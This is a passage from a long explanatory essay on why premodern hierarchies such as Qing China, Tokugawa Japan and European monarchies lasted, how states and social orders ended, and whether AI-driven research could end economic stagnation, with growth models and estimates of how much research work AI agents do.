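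Sng describes how magistrates exploited this. Some added so little to each household's tax bill that no one would contest it. Others demanded payment in copper coins at an exchange rate that favoured them. They avoided robbing the gentry, who could complain to the censors. By one rough estimate, an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century made 30,000 taels of silver a year in this way, at least a dozen times his legal pay. For 1,500 magistrates that comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million taels of tax silver that the state received each year in the 1840s. Rotation probably made the extortion worse, because a magistrate who would soon leave had little reason to care about the county's future.

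This limited how much the emperor could take. Suppose peasants revolt when they lose more than a quarter of their harvest. If officials in a province near the capital dare to steal only 5 per cent, the emperor can tax 20 per cent there. If officials in a distant province steal 15 per cent, he can tax only 10 per cent. *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng 2014), the published version of the study, confirms that the state taxed and administered lightly, especially far from Beijing. Economic growth could worsen the problem by giving officials more to steal. Qing tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then shrank, although the population and the economy kept growing.

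Ma and Rubin (2019) explain the low taxes differently in *The paradox of power*. An emperor could have paid his officials well and demanded high taxes in return, but they had no reason to trust him not to confiscate their wealth in a crisis. He therefore paid them little, demanded little tax and let them keep whatever else they collected. Because he couldn't see this extra income, he couldn't easily take it. On Sng's account, an emperor would have welcomed better supervision, because he could have stopped the theft and raised taxes. On Ma and Rubin's account, he might have preferred not to invest in it, because it could have destroyed the only assurance officials had that their wealth was safe from him. Both explanations fit the low taxes, and both mechanisms may have operated.

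The political scientist Yuhua Wang argues in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022) that rulers faced a choice between a strong state and a long reign. The great families of the Tang married one another and had relatives across the country, so they wanted a central government strong enough to protect their relatives everywhere. They were also united enough to overthrow an emperor. Rebellions destroyed these families in the late ninth century. Later officials had ties to their home regions but few to one another, which made it harder for them to organise a coup. They preferred protecting their relatives through local lineages to paying for a stronger state. Emperors survived longer, but the state's share of the economy shrank.

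The shrinking state fits the estimates of government services given earlier. According to a survey on the political history blog Broadstreet, the Qing left even policing and legal matters largely to local communities. But Sng's argument from distance and population growth predicts much of this decline too, so the decline doesn't show that emperors weakened the state by dividing the elite.

### Hostages in Edo

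The Tokugawa shoguns could not replace the roughly 260 hereditary lords with officials chosen by examination, so they controlled where the lords lived. From 1635 the shogun required the lords of formerly independent houses to spend alternate years in Edo, and in 1642 he extended the rule to most of the others. A lord's wife and heir had to live in the city permanently. Guards on the roads watched for guns going towards Edo and women leaving it, since either could mean a lord was preparing to revolt.

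The system deterred rebellion because a lord who rebelled would lose his family, and it also kept the lords short of money. Each had to maintain mansions in Edo and travel with hundreds of attendants, which often used up half or more of his income. The shoguns also confiscated domains, moved lords from one domain to another and made them get permission for marriages between their families. No lord went to war with the shogun between 1615 and the 1860s.

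But the lords kept their own armies and collected their own taxes within their domains. Sng and Moriguchi found that between 1650 and 1850, the Japanese state taxed more per head than the Chinese state and provided more local public goods. The shogun's revenue grew with the population, while Qing revenue fell after 1750. Supervision was probably better in Japan because the country was far smaller, and the lords probably had better incentives than Chinese officials because they expected their sons to inherit their domains.

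The shogun also had to be strong enough to keep the lords under watch. By 1862 he was already weak, so his government cut the lords' required stay in Edo to about a hundred days every three years and let their families go home. This made rebellion safer, and six years later an alliance led by two of the western domains overthrew the government.

### Hereditary privilege in Europe

Most medieval European kings lacked the means to impose either system. They paid for soldiers with land, and the families who held the land came to treat it as their inheritance. The land gave nobles something to lose in a civil war, but also castles and men to fight one with. Kokkonen and Sundell quote the historian Marc Bloch's remark that when a vassal had reason to go to war, his first thought was to fight his own lord. Later kings granted safer things. From 1604, French officials could pay a yearly fee for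 the right to pass on their posts, and those posts would be worth nothing if the monarchy collapsed.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, argue that bargaining with landowners made kings safer. They compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. European kings needed landowners to supply their armies, so they had to accept limits on their power, and nobles with secure rights had less reason to rebel. Sultans relied on mamluks, slave soldiers brought from non-Muslim lands, and had less need to bargain with local elites.

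The mamluks, much like Chinese magistrates posted to a distant province, had no local ties. But they were armed, and in 1250 they took over Egypt. Separating officials from local society may protect a ruler against disloyal tax collectors but not against a disloyal army.

A comparison with China casts doubt on whether limits on royal power were necessary for long reigns. In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) uses data on more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800 to dispute that European rulers were exceptionally stable. Wang instead emphasizes marriage and inheritance rules. A Chinese emperor could have sons by many women, and any of those sons might succeed him. In Europe, the Church allowed a king one wife at a time and generally barred illegitimate sons from the throne.

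### The danger of naming an heir

*The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022) describes the death of a European monarch as a time of insecurity that often brought civil war or war with other states. Nobles who expected a struggle would prepare for it while the king was alive, and some might strike first. If the king named an heir, nobles knew whom to support and could expect to keep their privileges. But the heir would then gain power from the king's death and would have followers who wanted him to take power.

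The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, reduces both dangers because a son is young enough to wait. Suppose the king is 45 and everyone expects to live to 60. His brother, aged 40, would reign for 5 years if he waited and 20 if he seized the throne now. If a failed coup means death, a plot increases his expected years on the throne when its chance of success is above 25 per cent. The king's son, aged 20, would reign for 25 years if he waited and 40 if he seized the throne now, so his chance of success would have to be above 62.5 per cent.

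The Qing solved the problem differently, by keeping the heir's name secret. The Kangxi emperor had named a crown prince, removed him twice, and left his other sons competing for the throne. His successor, Yongzheng, wrote down his heir's name in 1723 and had it sealed in a box in the palace until his own death. Officials knew there was an heir but not who he was, so they could not gather around him. Each of the six emperors who reigned between 1644 and 1850 passed the throne to one of his sons.

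### What happened to 961 European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states an elite chose the king, usually from one family. In others, mostly Slavic, the throne went to the king's eldest brother before any of his sons, a rule called agnatic seniority. The rest practised primogeniture.

| | Eldest son | Election | Eldest brother |
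|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost power to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average years older than successor | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Falls per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

*The last row divides the share who lost power by the average reign.*

The researchers counted monarchs whom domestic rivals murdered or forced out, and those who died in civil wars. They compared hazard rates, or the chance that a reigning monarch would lose the throne in the next year. After adjusting for religion, foreign threats, parliaments and the age of the state, they found that the hazard was 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was about two-thirds lower when they compared only periods within the same state. The hazard under agnatic seniority was roughly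 two and a half times as high as under election, which suggests that an heir close to the king's age was more dangerous than having no clear heir.

The within-state comparison is the best evidence that primogeniture itself mattered, though only 12 states changed their rules. Kings may have been able to introduce primogeniture only once they were already secure. The researchers also counted a new rule as in force only if it produced at least one proper succession and the new monarch survived his first year. This excludes attempts at primogeniture that failed immediately, which makes primogeniture look somewhat safer.

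They also found that kings whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to have lost power as kings whose sons did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a brother who overthrows the king usually succeeds him, while the king's son rarely does. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives helped monarchs more often than they threatened them. In 27 European monarchies, royal men mainly reduced the danger from outside the family, and royal women reduced it from both outside and inside.

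The same data provide a partial test of Blaydes and Chaney's argument. Across states, monarchs with parliaments were about half as likely to lose power at any given time as those without, but there was no measurable difference when comparing monarchs within the same state. One possible explanation is that parliaments were more common in countries where kings were already safe. However, the data record only whether a parliament met at least once in a century, and they provide little evidence about the earlier feudal bargains.

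Primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were better prepared for battle. For the first two or three centuries, states with primogeniture were more likely than others to lose their monarch to a foreign enemy, but after that they were less likely to.

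Ten of the 19 states that always practised primogeniture were still independent in 1800, and foreign armies had conquered only one of the others. All 11 that never adopted it had lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But location may explain much of the difference, because the 11 include Byzantium, Serbia, Bosnia and Wallachia, which lay in the path of the Ottomans, and Kiev, which the Mongols destroyed.

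### When the ruler fell and the ranks remained

Kokkonen and Sundell's percentages imply that about 330 of the 961 monarchs lost power to domestic rivals. They found only three cases in which people outside the elite may have been responsible, all during the English revolution of 1688 and the late eighteenth-century revolutions in France and the Netherlands. Almost every other overthrow moved the crown from one member of the elite to another, and peasants kept paying rent and taxes to the same sort of people.

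Primogeniture therefore mainly protected kings and their dynasties. It helped preserve the social order more directly when noble families used it to keep their estates whole. The Edo residence rule also protected a regime, keeping the Tokugawa in power by making rebellion dangerous. The lords had no reason to restore the rule once the Tokugawa were gone.

Hereditary privilege did more to preserve the social hierarchy than to help kings. Polish nobles elected their kings from 1573 and made each one swear to respect their rights, which left the monarchy weak. Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795, but many nobles kept their estates and serfs well into the nineteenth century.

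Chinese examinations, together with the rotation of officials, protected the reigning emperor from his officials, and they also trained people whom the next dynasty would need. The Mongols had little use for the examinations at first but brought them back in 1315. The Manchus held their first round in 1646, two years after taking Beijing. Families that had studied for office under the Ming could therefore seek it under the Qing, and conquerors who kept the examinations gained administrators who already knew how to collect taxes.

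## What brought these societies to an end

The Ming dynasty ruled China for 276 years and the Tokugawa ruled Japan for 265. China's social order survived the fall of the Ming, while Japan's ended with the Tokugawa. An explanation of how hierarchies ended therefore has to cover both how often regimes fell and why the social order ended with only some of them.

### Hazard rates

If a state's hazard rate, its chance of ending in the next year, is a constant h, its chance of lasting t years is

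(1 − h)^t

If a state has the same chance h of ending each year, a half-life of 200 years means that (1 − h)^200 = 0.5, so h is about 0.35 per cent. The chance of lasting 1,000 years, or five half-lives, is then 0.5^5, about 3 per cent. The average life is 1/h, or 289 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few states last a very long time.

If states collapse at a constant rate, one that has stood for 500 years is as likely to fall next year as one founded last year. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate. Their half-life was ten years, which means a reign had about a 6.7 per cent chance of ending in any given year.

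Empires may follow the same rule on a longer scale. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age, but the sample had only about 40 cases. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires, which lasted an average of 298 years, with a median of 210. If the risk of collapse were constant, that average would imply a median of 207. About six of the empires should also have lasted more than 1,000 years, and five did. The fit is worse for the longest-lived empires. Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India each lasted around 2,000 years, but a constant risk predicts only 0.2 such empires in a sample of this size. Ciliberti's statistical test found no significant departure from a constant risk, but it used a curve fitted to the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

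### Do states age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues analysed 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) and found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. In humans the risk of death keeps rising, doubling every six or seven years according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A few states can survive for a very long time because their risk levels off.

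The states come from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), whose full version lists more than 440 states over five millennia. It defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them. The start and end dates are rough, but most experts accept them. An "end" may be a complete collapse, the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another, or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire.

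Kemp, who also worked on the survival study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties. It also appeared in 291 polities from Seshat, another historical database. Seshat was one of the main sources for MOROS, so this second result is weaker support than a match in an independent database would be.

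Some of the apparent ageing may come from how the states were chosen. To qualify for MOROS, a state needed institutions that did not rely on its ruler's charisma. This might exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death, which would make young states look safer than they were. Ciliberti's sample, by contrast, includes empires that lasted only a few years. Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates or statehood were uncertain, including Elam and the Venetian Empire, which Ciliberti counts among the five longest-lived empires. Leaving these two out makes old states look more fragile.

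Differences in fragility between states create a bias in the opposite direction, because they should make the measured risk fall with age. Suppose half of all new states have a constant 1 per cent risk of ending each year and the other half 0.2 per cent. The average risk starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.33 per cent, although no individual state has become safer. If the measured risk rises with age anyway, the risk to individual states may be rising faster than the figures suggest, and it may keep rising after the measured risk levels off.

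So the studies leave open how a state's risk of ending changed over its first two centuries. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the researchers' cautious conclusion that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth" that fades. The studies roughly agree that a state past the age of 200 was neither especially safe nor doomed.

### The fall of a regime and the fall of an order

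All of these studies count regimes. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, warns users not to confuse the dataset's entries with societies or civilisations. It also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even that version would count a state as ended if foreigners ruled it for longer than that but kept the old ranks and taxes.

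Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of social orders, but they could last much longer than regimes. If regimes have a half-life of 200 years and one regime collapse in ten also destroys the social order, the order has a half-life of about 2,000 years and a 71 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If every collapse destroyed the order, that chance would be 3 per cent. China's imperial order lasted 2,132 years, which would be very unlikely if social orders ended as often as regimes typically do, but unsurprising if they ended a tenth as often.

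The calculation assumes that a social order can end only when a regime falls, but English villeinage faded away under a monarchy that survived. Still, the share of regime falls that also destroy the social order is probably the more important number, and it depends on what brings the regime down.

### Too many heirs and too little revenue

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few might weaken a state as it ages, but they did not test any of these causes. The argument about complexity comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who thought that societies solve each new problem by adding administrators, until the burden outweighs the benefit. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) simulates this with labourers who become administrators and, in the basic version, never go back.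 China fits this explanation poorly, because its government shrank relative to the economy under the Ming and the Qing, and both dynasties still fell.

The most developed account of internal breakdown is structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in the 1980s. It traces the effects of population growth on three groups.

Ordinary people come under pressure first. As their numbers rise, wages fall and rents go up, and many of the young move to towns, where protests are easier to organise. The elite profits from high rents and cheap labour, so more families can afford to compete for high office, but the number of offices hardly changes. If a kingdom has 500 posts for 1,000 elite families, and each family leaves an average of 1.3 heirs who expect to live as their parents did, then after four generations there are about 2,860 families and still 500 posts. The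 ecologist Peter Turchin, who extended the theory, calls this elite overproduction. The state comes under pressure last. Prices rise with population, armies cost more, and the revenue from taxes fixed long ago buys less. The ruler then asks for higher taxes, and the elite, now crowded and anxious, refuses.

A revolution requires all three of these problems, so Goldstone combined measures of them into a single index of political stress. Turchin's version multiplies the three measures, so if each rises by half, the index more than triples.

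For England, the index was low before the seventeenth century and peaked between 1640 and 1660, the years of the civil war and the republic. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, also recalls finding that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion from 1500 to 1900, but had hardly grown in two calmer periods, roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760. Proponents have since applied the theory to many other places. *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory* counts about 20 past societies in which it "retrodicted" instability, meaning it fitted events that had already happened.

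Few historians were persuaded. By Goldstone's account, the sociologist Theda Skocpol objected that people do not simply rebel when their numbers grow, and doubted that the population data were good enough. Lawrence Stone, a historian of England, published a damning review. Roger Schofield disputed the argument about Tudor prices and royal finances, and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed its application to Germany. In *A review essay on End Times*, about Turchin's latest book, Goldstone (2023) still maintains that the theory explains dozens of cases better than any rival, but admits to being "anything but an objective reviewer".

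The calm periods had more unrest than the theory predicts. The German Peasants' War, one of the largest popular revolts in European history, broke out in 1524. The revolt of the Chinese generals against the Kangxi emperor began in 1673. A defender of the theory could call both minor because neither overthrew the state, but that makes success part of the definition of a major rebellion. The revolutions also came in a few waves, each affecting several countries at once. A dozen upheavals in the 1640s are not independent tests of the theory, because bad harvests and wars were hitting all of these countries at the same time.

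The outcome of a crisis is harder to predict than the crisis itself. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) describe 168 crises, with outcomes ranging from a palace coup to the collapse of the whole society. They examine four in which reform prevented the worst outcomes: the early Roman republic, England and Russia in the nineteenth century, and the United States in the Progressive Era around 1900. Hoyer and colleagues, who include Turchin, accept that the theory does not predict the form or severity of a crisis.

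In this theory, a crisis usually relieves the pressures that caused it. War and famine reduce the population, rival elite families ruin one another, and a new government starts with fewer claimants and better finances. The cycle then begins again. This is roughly what happened when the Qing replaced the Ming. If the theory is right, such breakdowns helped hierarchies persist by reducing the number of heirs competing for elite positions.

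### An elite that never shrinks

*Population Collapse in Elite-Dominated Societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) presents a mathematical model of an extreme case, in which commoners produce all the food and elites produce none but eat more per head. In the model, people who eat better have at least as many surviving children as those who eat worse. When food per commoner falls to the level where the commoner population holds steady, the elites still eat well and keep multiplying, so the two populations never level off together.

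If a society's elite always grows at least as fast as its commoners, the number of commoners per elite member can fall but never rise. Suppose each elite member eats ten times as much as a commoner, and the elite grows by 2 per cent a year while the number of commoners stays constant. A society that begins with 1,000 commoners per elite member has 138 after a century and 19 after two, when the elite eats a third of the food. After three centuries, it has fewer than three. Akhavan and Yorke prove that if such an elite also depends on the commoners for food, both groups must eventually die out, whatever the model's exact equations.

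In an extended version of the model, some elites become commoners. The number who drop out each year is μE², where E is the size of the elite and μ is a constant, so the share who drop out, μE, rises as the elite grows. If μ is 0.00001 and the elite would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, it stops growing at 2,000 members. The society can then settle into an equilibrium in which commoners die slightly faster than they are born and elites who drop out make up the difference.

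Fewer births among the elite have a similar effect. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) uses a related model, which reaches a stable unequal society when the elite's birth rate is 2 per cent and the commoners' is 6.5 per cent.

This is a poor description of how hierarchies fell, because none of the five long-lived orders ended with everybody dead, and real elites were always losing members. It is more useful for explaining what the durable hierarchies had in common. Akhavan and Yorke point to primogeniture, which left younger sons to find their own living. Chinese families divided their land among all the sons, and a gentry family that produced no new degree-holders could become peasants within a few generations. A hierarchy could last indefinitely while individual families fell out of it, and losing them probably helped it last longer.

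### The same plague and two kinds of peasant

The Black Death made labour scarce, which strengthened peasants against their lords. Serfdom faded in England, but east of the river Elbe, lords later tightened their control. A Polish law of 1496 restricted peasants' right to leave, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week, which later rose to three or more on many estates. In Russia, a code of 1497 let peasants move only in the two weeks around St George's Day in November, and a code of 1649 bound them to their lords permanently.

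The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. For example, a peasant family on an estate might grow 12 measures of grain a year and need 5 to live. If the family could move to empty land and grow 10, the lord can charge a free tenant no more than 2. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can take 7, so he gains 5 measures from coercion, minus the cost of guards and courts. If all the land is taken and a family that leaves can earn only 6 as hired labourers, a free tenant will pay a rent of 6, and coercion would add just 1. Serfdom therefore becomes less profitable as land becomes scarce, and lords lose less by giving it up.

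Domar's argument that abundant land leads to serfdom fits Russia well. In the 1550s, Ivan IV conquered the lands along the Volga, and peasants began to leave the centre for the new frontier. The tsar relied on cavalrymen who had small estates and could not keep their workers. But England also had more land per peasant after the plague, so by the same logic serfdom should have returned there. Domar acknowledged this difficulty and concluded that economics alone could not determine the outcome.

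In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner argued that the fall in population could not be the cause, because it was followed by freedom for peasants in the west and serfdom in the east. He argued that the relative power of lords and peasants decided the outcome. Villages in western Germany had spent centuries winning control over their common land and choosing their own officials, so they could resist together. In the east, lords had directed much of the settlement, and villages had less experience of acting as a group. Brenner added that French kings protected peasants' land from the nobles because the kings wanted to tax it themselves.

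Critics replied that many eastern villages had been founded on generous terms and had their own courts and headmen, so they were not obviously weaker than western ones to begin with. The comparison is also loose, because eastern serfdom hardened mainly between 1500 and 1650, more than a century after the plague, when lords near the Baltic were selling grain to western cities. Poland may also have lost far fewer people than England did, since fossil pollen suggests that Polish farming kept expanding through the plague years.

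Domar's and Brenner's explanations are more compatible than the debate between their followers implies. Scarce labour makes coercion more valuable to lords as a group, but it also gives each lord a reason to take in his neighbour's runaways at a lower rent. Lords could therefore hold their peasants through a labour shortage only if someone could stop them from taking each other's workers. English landlords had a Parliament that capped wages, but they broke its rules because they needed workers. In Russia, great landowners also lured peasants away from small landowners. The small landowners petitioned the tsar, who needed their cavalry, and the code of 1649 abolished the time limit for reclaiming a runaway.

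### Conquest and stronger neighbours

More regimes fell to foreign armies than to peasant revolts. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of Old World states in which 30 per cent broke down from internal structural-demographic pressure and the rest were annexed by their neighbours. In the simulation, the largest empires all broke down from within because no rival was big enough to annex them. These proportions depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a useful corrective to theories based only on internal causes.

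For thousands of years, conquest mostly changed who received the taxes. War favoured large farming states over small ones. *Spread of the cycles* cites an estimate that such states had three times the population density of farming regions without a state. A victor wanted the farmers to keep producing, and the defeated ruler's officials knew how to collect taxes from them. The Manchus kept the Chinese civil service examinations. The Spanish in Peru kept the Inca labour draft and the local headmen who ran it, even as disease killed most of the population.

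Conquerors destroyed the old hierarchy when they had no use for it. French armies abolished guilds and noble privileges in the Rhineland in the 1790s. After 1945, the American occupation made Japanese landlords sell most of their land, which their tenants bought cheaply. Both occupiers had armies and revenues that didn't depend on the local elite. In India, the old hierarchy largely survived British rule because the British relied on Indian landlords and soldiers, and because caste had never depended much on who governed.

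From about 1800, military defeat could undermine a social order even if the victor didn't occupy the country. Societies of lords and serfs were at a disadvantage against industrial and mass armies, so their rulers began to dismantle the old order themselves. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army. Russia did so in 1861, after losing the Crimean War. Goldstone notes that Russia's reforms held off revolution for a generation, although the freed serfs had to pay for their release. In both countries the landowners kept much of their land and influence. Japan's rulers moved faster after American ships arrived in 1853.

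China's hierarchical order ended in stages. Japan defeated China in 1895, foreign troops occupied Beijing in 1900, and in 1905 the court abolished the examinations that had supplied its officials for centuries. The order thus lost its central institution seven years before the dynasty fell. Landlords went on collecting rent until the Communists took their land around 1950. Earlier invaders had wanted grain and silver from the countryside, which Chinese officials could provide. A classical education was of little help against steamships and modern artillery, so the court no longer had a strong reason to preserve it.

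### The conditions compared

Some of the conditions in the table kept incomes low, while others protected a regime or the social hierarchy. Each condition has at least one exception.

| Condition | What it did | Supporting case | Case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth after gains in income | Slowly pulled incomes back down | England, where wages fell as the population recovered between 1450 and 1630 | Japan, where income rose by 35 per cent between 1600 and 1846 and did not fall back |
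| Slow invention | Kept gains small enough for population growth to absorb | China, where productivity did not accelerate over nine centuries | Holland, where productivity grew by almost 0.8 per cent a year from the 1540s to the 1620s |
| Harvests that rulers could see and store | Made a central state profitable | Egypt, with its visible floods and cheap river transport | Egypt again, where central rule broke down three times beside the same river |
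| Shunning and marriage within the group | Kept ranks apart with little help from the state | Caste in India | England, where villein status passed from father to son and still disappeared |
| Rulers' resistance to new technology | Delayed the rise of rivals to the landed elite | Austria under Francis I | Britain, where landowners held power and let industry grow |
| Officials without a local base | Made coups by the elite rare | China from the Song dynasty onwards | Egypt in 1250, where slave soldiers without local ties seized power |
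| Few claimants to each elite post | Limited conflict within the elite | England, where claimants multiplied before the civil war | Qing China, which had about 50 degree-holders for every post in the early nineteenth century and lasted until 1912 |
| Lords who could act together | Kept peasants bound when labour was scarce | Russia, where the state returned runaways | England, where landlords controlled Parliament and still failed to hold wages down |
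| No stronger rival nearby | Spared rulers the need to reform | Japan before 1853 | China, which lost the Opium War in 1842 and kept its examinations for another 63 years |

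## Whether AI would end economic stagnation

In the old farming societies, people invented slowly, and population growth eventually absorbed the gains. Late in the nineteenth century, better-off families in rich countries began to have fewer children, so population growth absorbed less of the gains. AI may now remove the other condition for stagnation, slow invention, because it could produce new ideas without more people.

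### How much research AI does now

OpenAI, a leading AI company, tracks the work its researchers give to its agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

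Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). People still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on its initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights.

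Suppose a project consists of 100 equal tasks and agents finish 46 of them instantly. People still need the usual time for the other 54, so the project goes at most 1.85 times as fast. If agents could do 90 tasks, it would go ten times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of each researcher's day. Computing power could also limit progress.

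### Why growth might accelerate

In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. AI could restore this loop, because a society can use extra output to build more AI workers, just as it now uses output to build machines.

Let N be the number of AI workers. Each produces B units of output a year and costs one unit to build. If their owners reinvest a share s of the output, then, ignoring wear and tear,

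growth rate of N = s × B

With B at 0.5 and s at 0.2, the number of AI workers and total output both grow by 10 per cent a year. This growth does not slow as N rises, because AI workers don't need people to operate them. Today's machines do need people, and labour earns about 60 per cent of income, so doubling the machines without adding people would raise output by only about a third.

If some of the AI workers do research, B rises too. Once B reaches 1, growth is 20 per cent a year, and output doubles in less than four years instead of just over seven.

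New ideas may become harder to find, but that alone would not stop economic growth from accelerating. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that each doubling of the stock of ideas takes eight times as much research as the last. If the number of AI researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, the stock of ideas grows by about 3.3 per cent a year. Economic growth therefore keeps speeding up, though less quickly than it would if ideas did not become harder to find.

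### Bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect a slow acceleration in their main scenario. They model production as a chain of essential tasks, in which output depends mostly on the weakest link. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Their main estimates set σ at 0.3, and whenever it is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

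If AI did some tasks perfectly and for nothing, and those tasks had accounted for a share c of all costs, output would rise by a factor of

[1 / (1 − c)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and the rest of the economy (σ) is 0.3, automating all cognitive work perfectly would raise output by a little under 20 per cent.

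The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated tasks produce nothing. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and output would rise by 78 per cent. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
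|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

*Output as a multiple of its level before automation*

A programmer can't become an electrician overnight, so the actual gain is probably between the values in the columns. In every column, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

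In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, people and machines can move between tasks, and automation can speed up research. In the main scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have improved across American private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Nobody expects infinite income, but the model produces it because nothing else in the model stops growth from accelerating.

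If people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Even at that rate, income per head would double every 140 years, growing about four times as fast as it did in Tokugawa Japan, so the economy would not be stagnant.

The forecast depends on a shaky measurement of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT's research tool. Using it, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

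Critics also doubt that old machines are a good guide to AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to different views of weak links. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 in a blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The post discusses a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which the fastest scenario reached 13 per cent, and the blogger thinks automation will come sooner than that scenario allows.

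AGI would settle much of this dispute, because by definition it would remove any weak links that consist of human work, except in services whose customers want a human being, such as a priest or a footballer. As other things became cheap, these services could take up most of people's spending, and measured growth would slow, but people would still have far more of everything else. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a slow approach to AGI, but a much weaker reason to expect stagnation after it.

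Energy and materials would still be scarce. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that data centres could push up energy costs and keep interest rates high. It also calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. The calculation may be a fair warning about the next few years, but it assumes that AI does little for construction or care. Expensive electricity also makes power stations more profitable to build, and AGI could build them too.

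### How output can rise while wages fall

As Krugman explains, technology that strongly favours capital can reduce wages even as it raises GDP. Suppose output rises tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. Total wages are then 10 × 3/60, or half, of what they were. If the population has not changed, income per head has risen tenfold, so the economy is not stagnant, but people who live on wages alone are poorer. The economist David Ricardo reached a similar conclusion about the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

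Anthropic, another leading AI company, has published a model of the American economy that produces a milder version of this result. In its most extreme scenario, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy*, output in 2030 is 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent, so workers as a group earn only half a per cent more.

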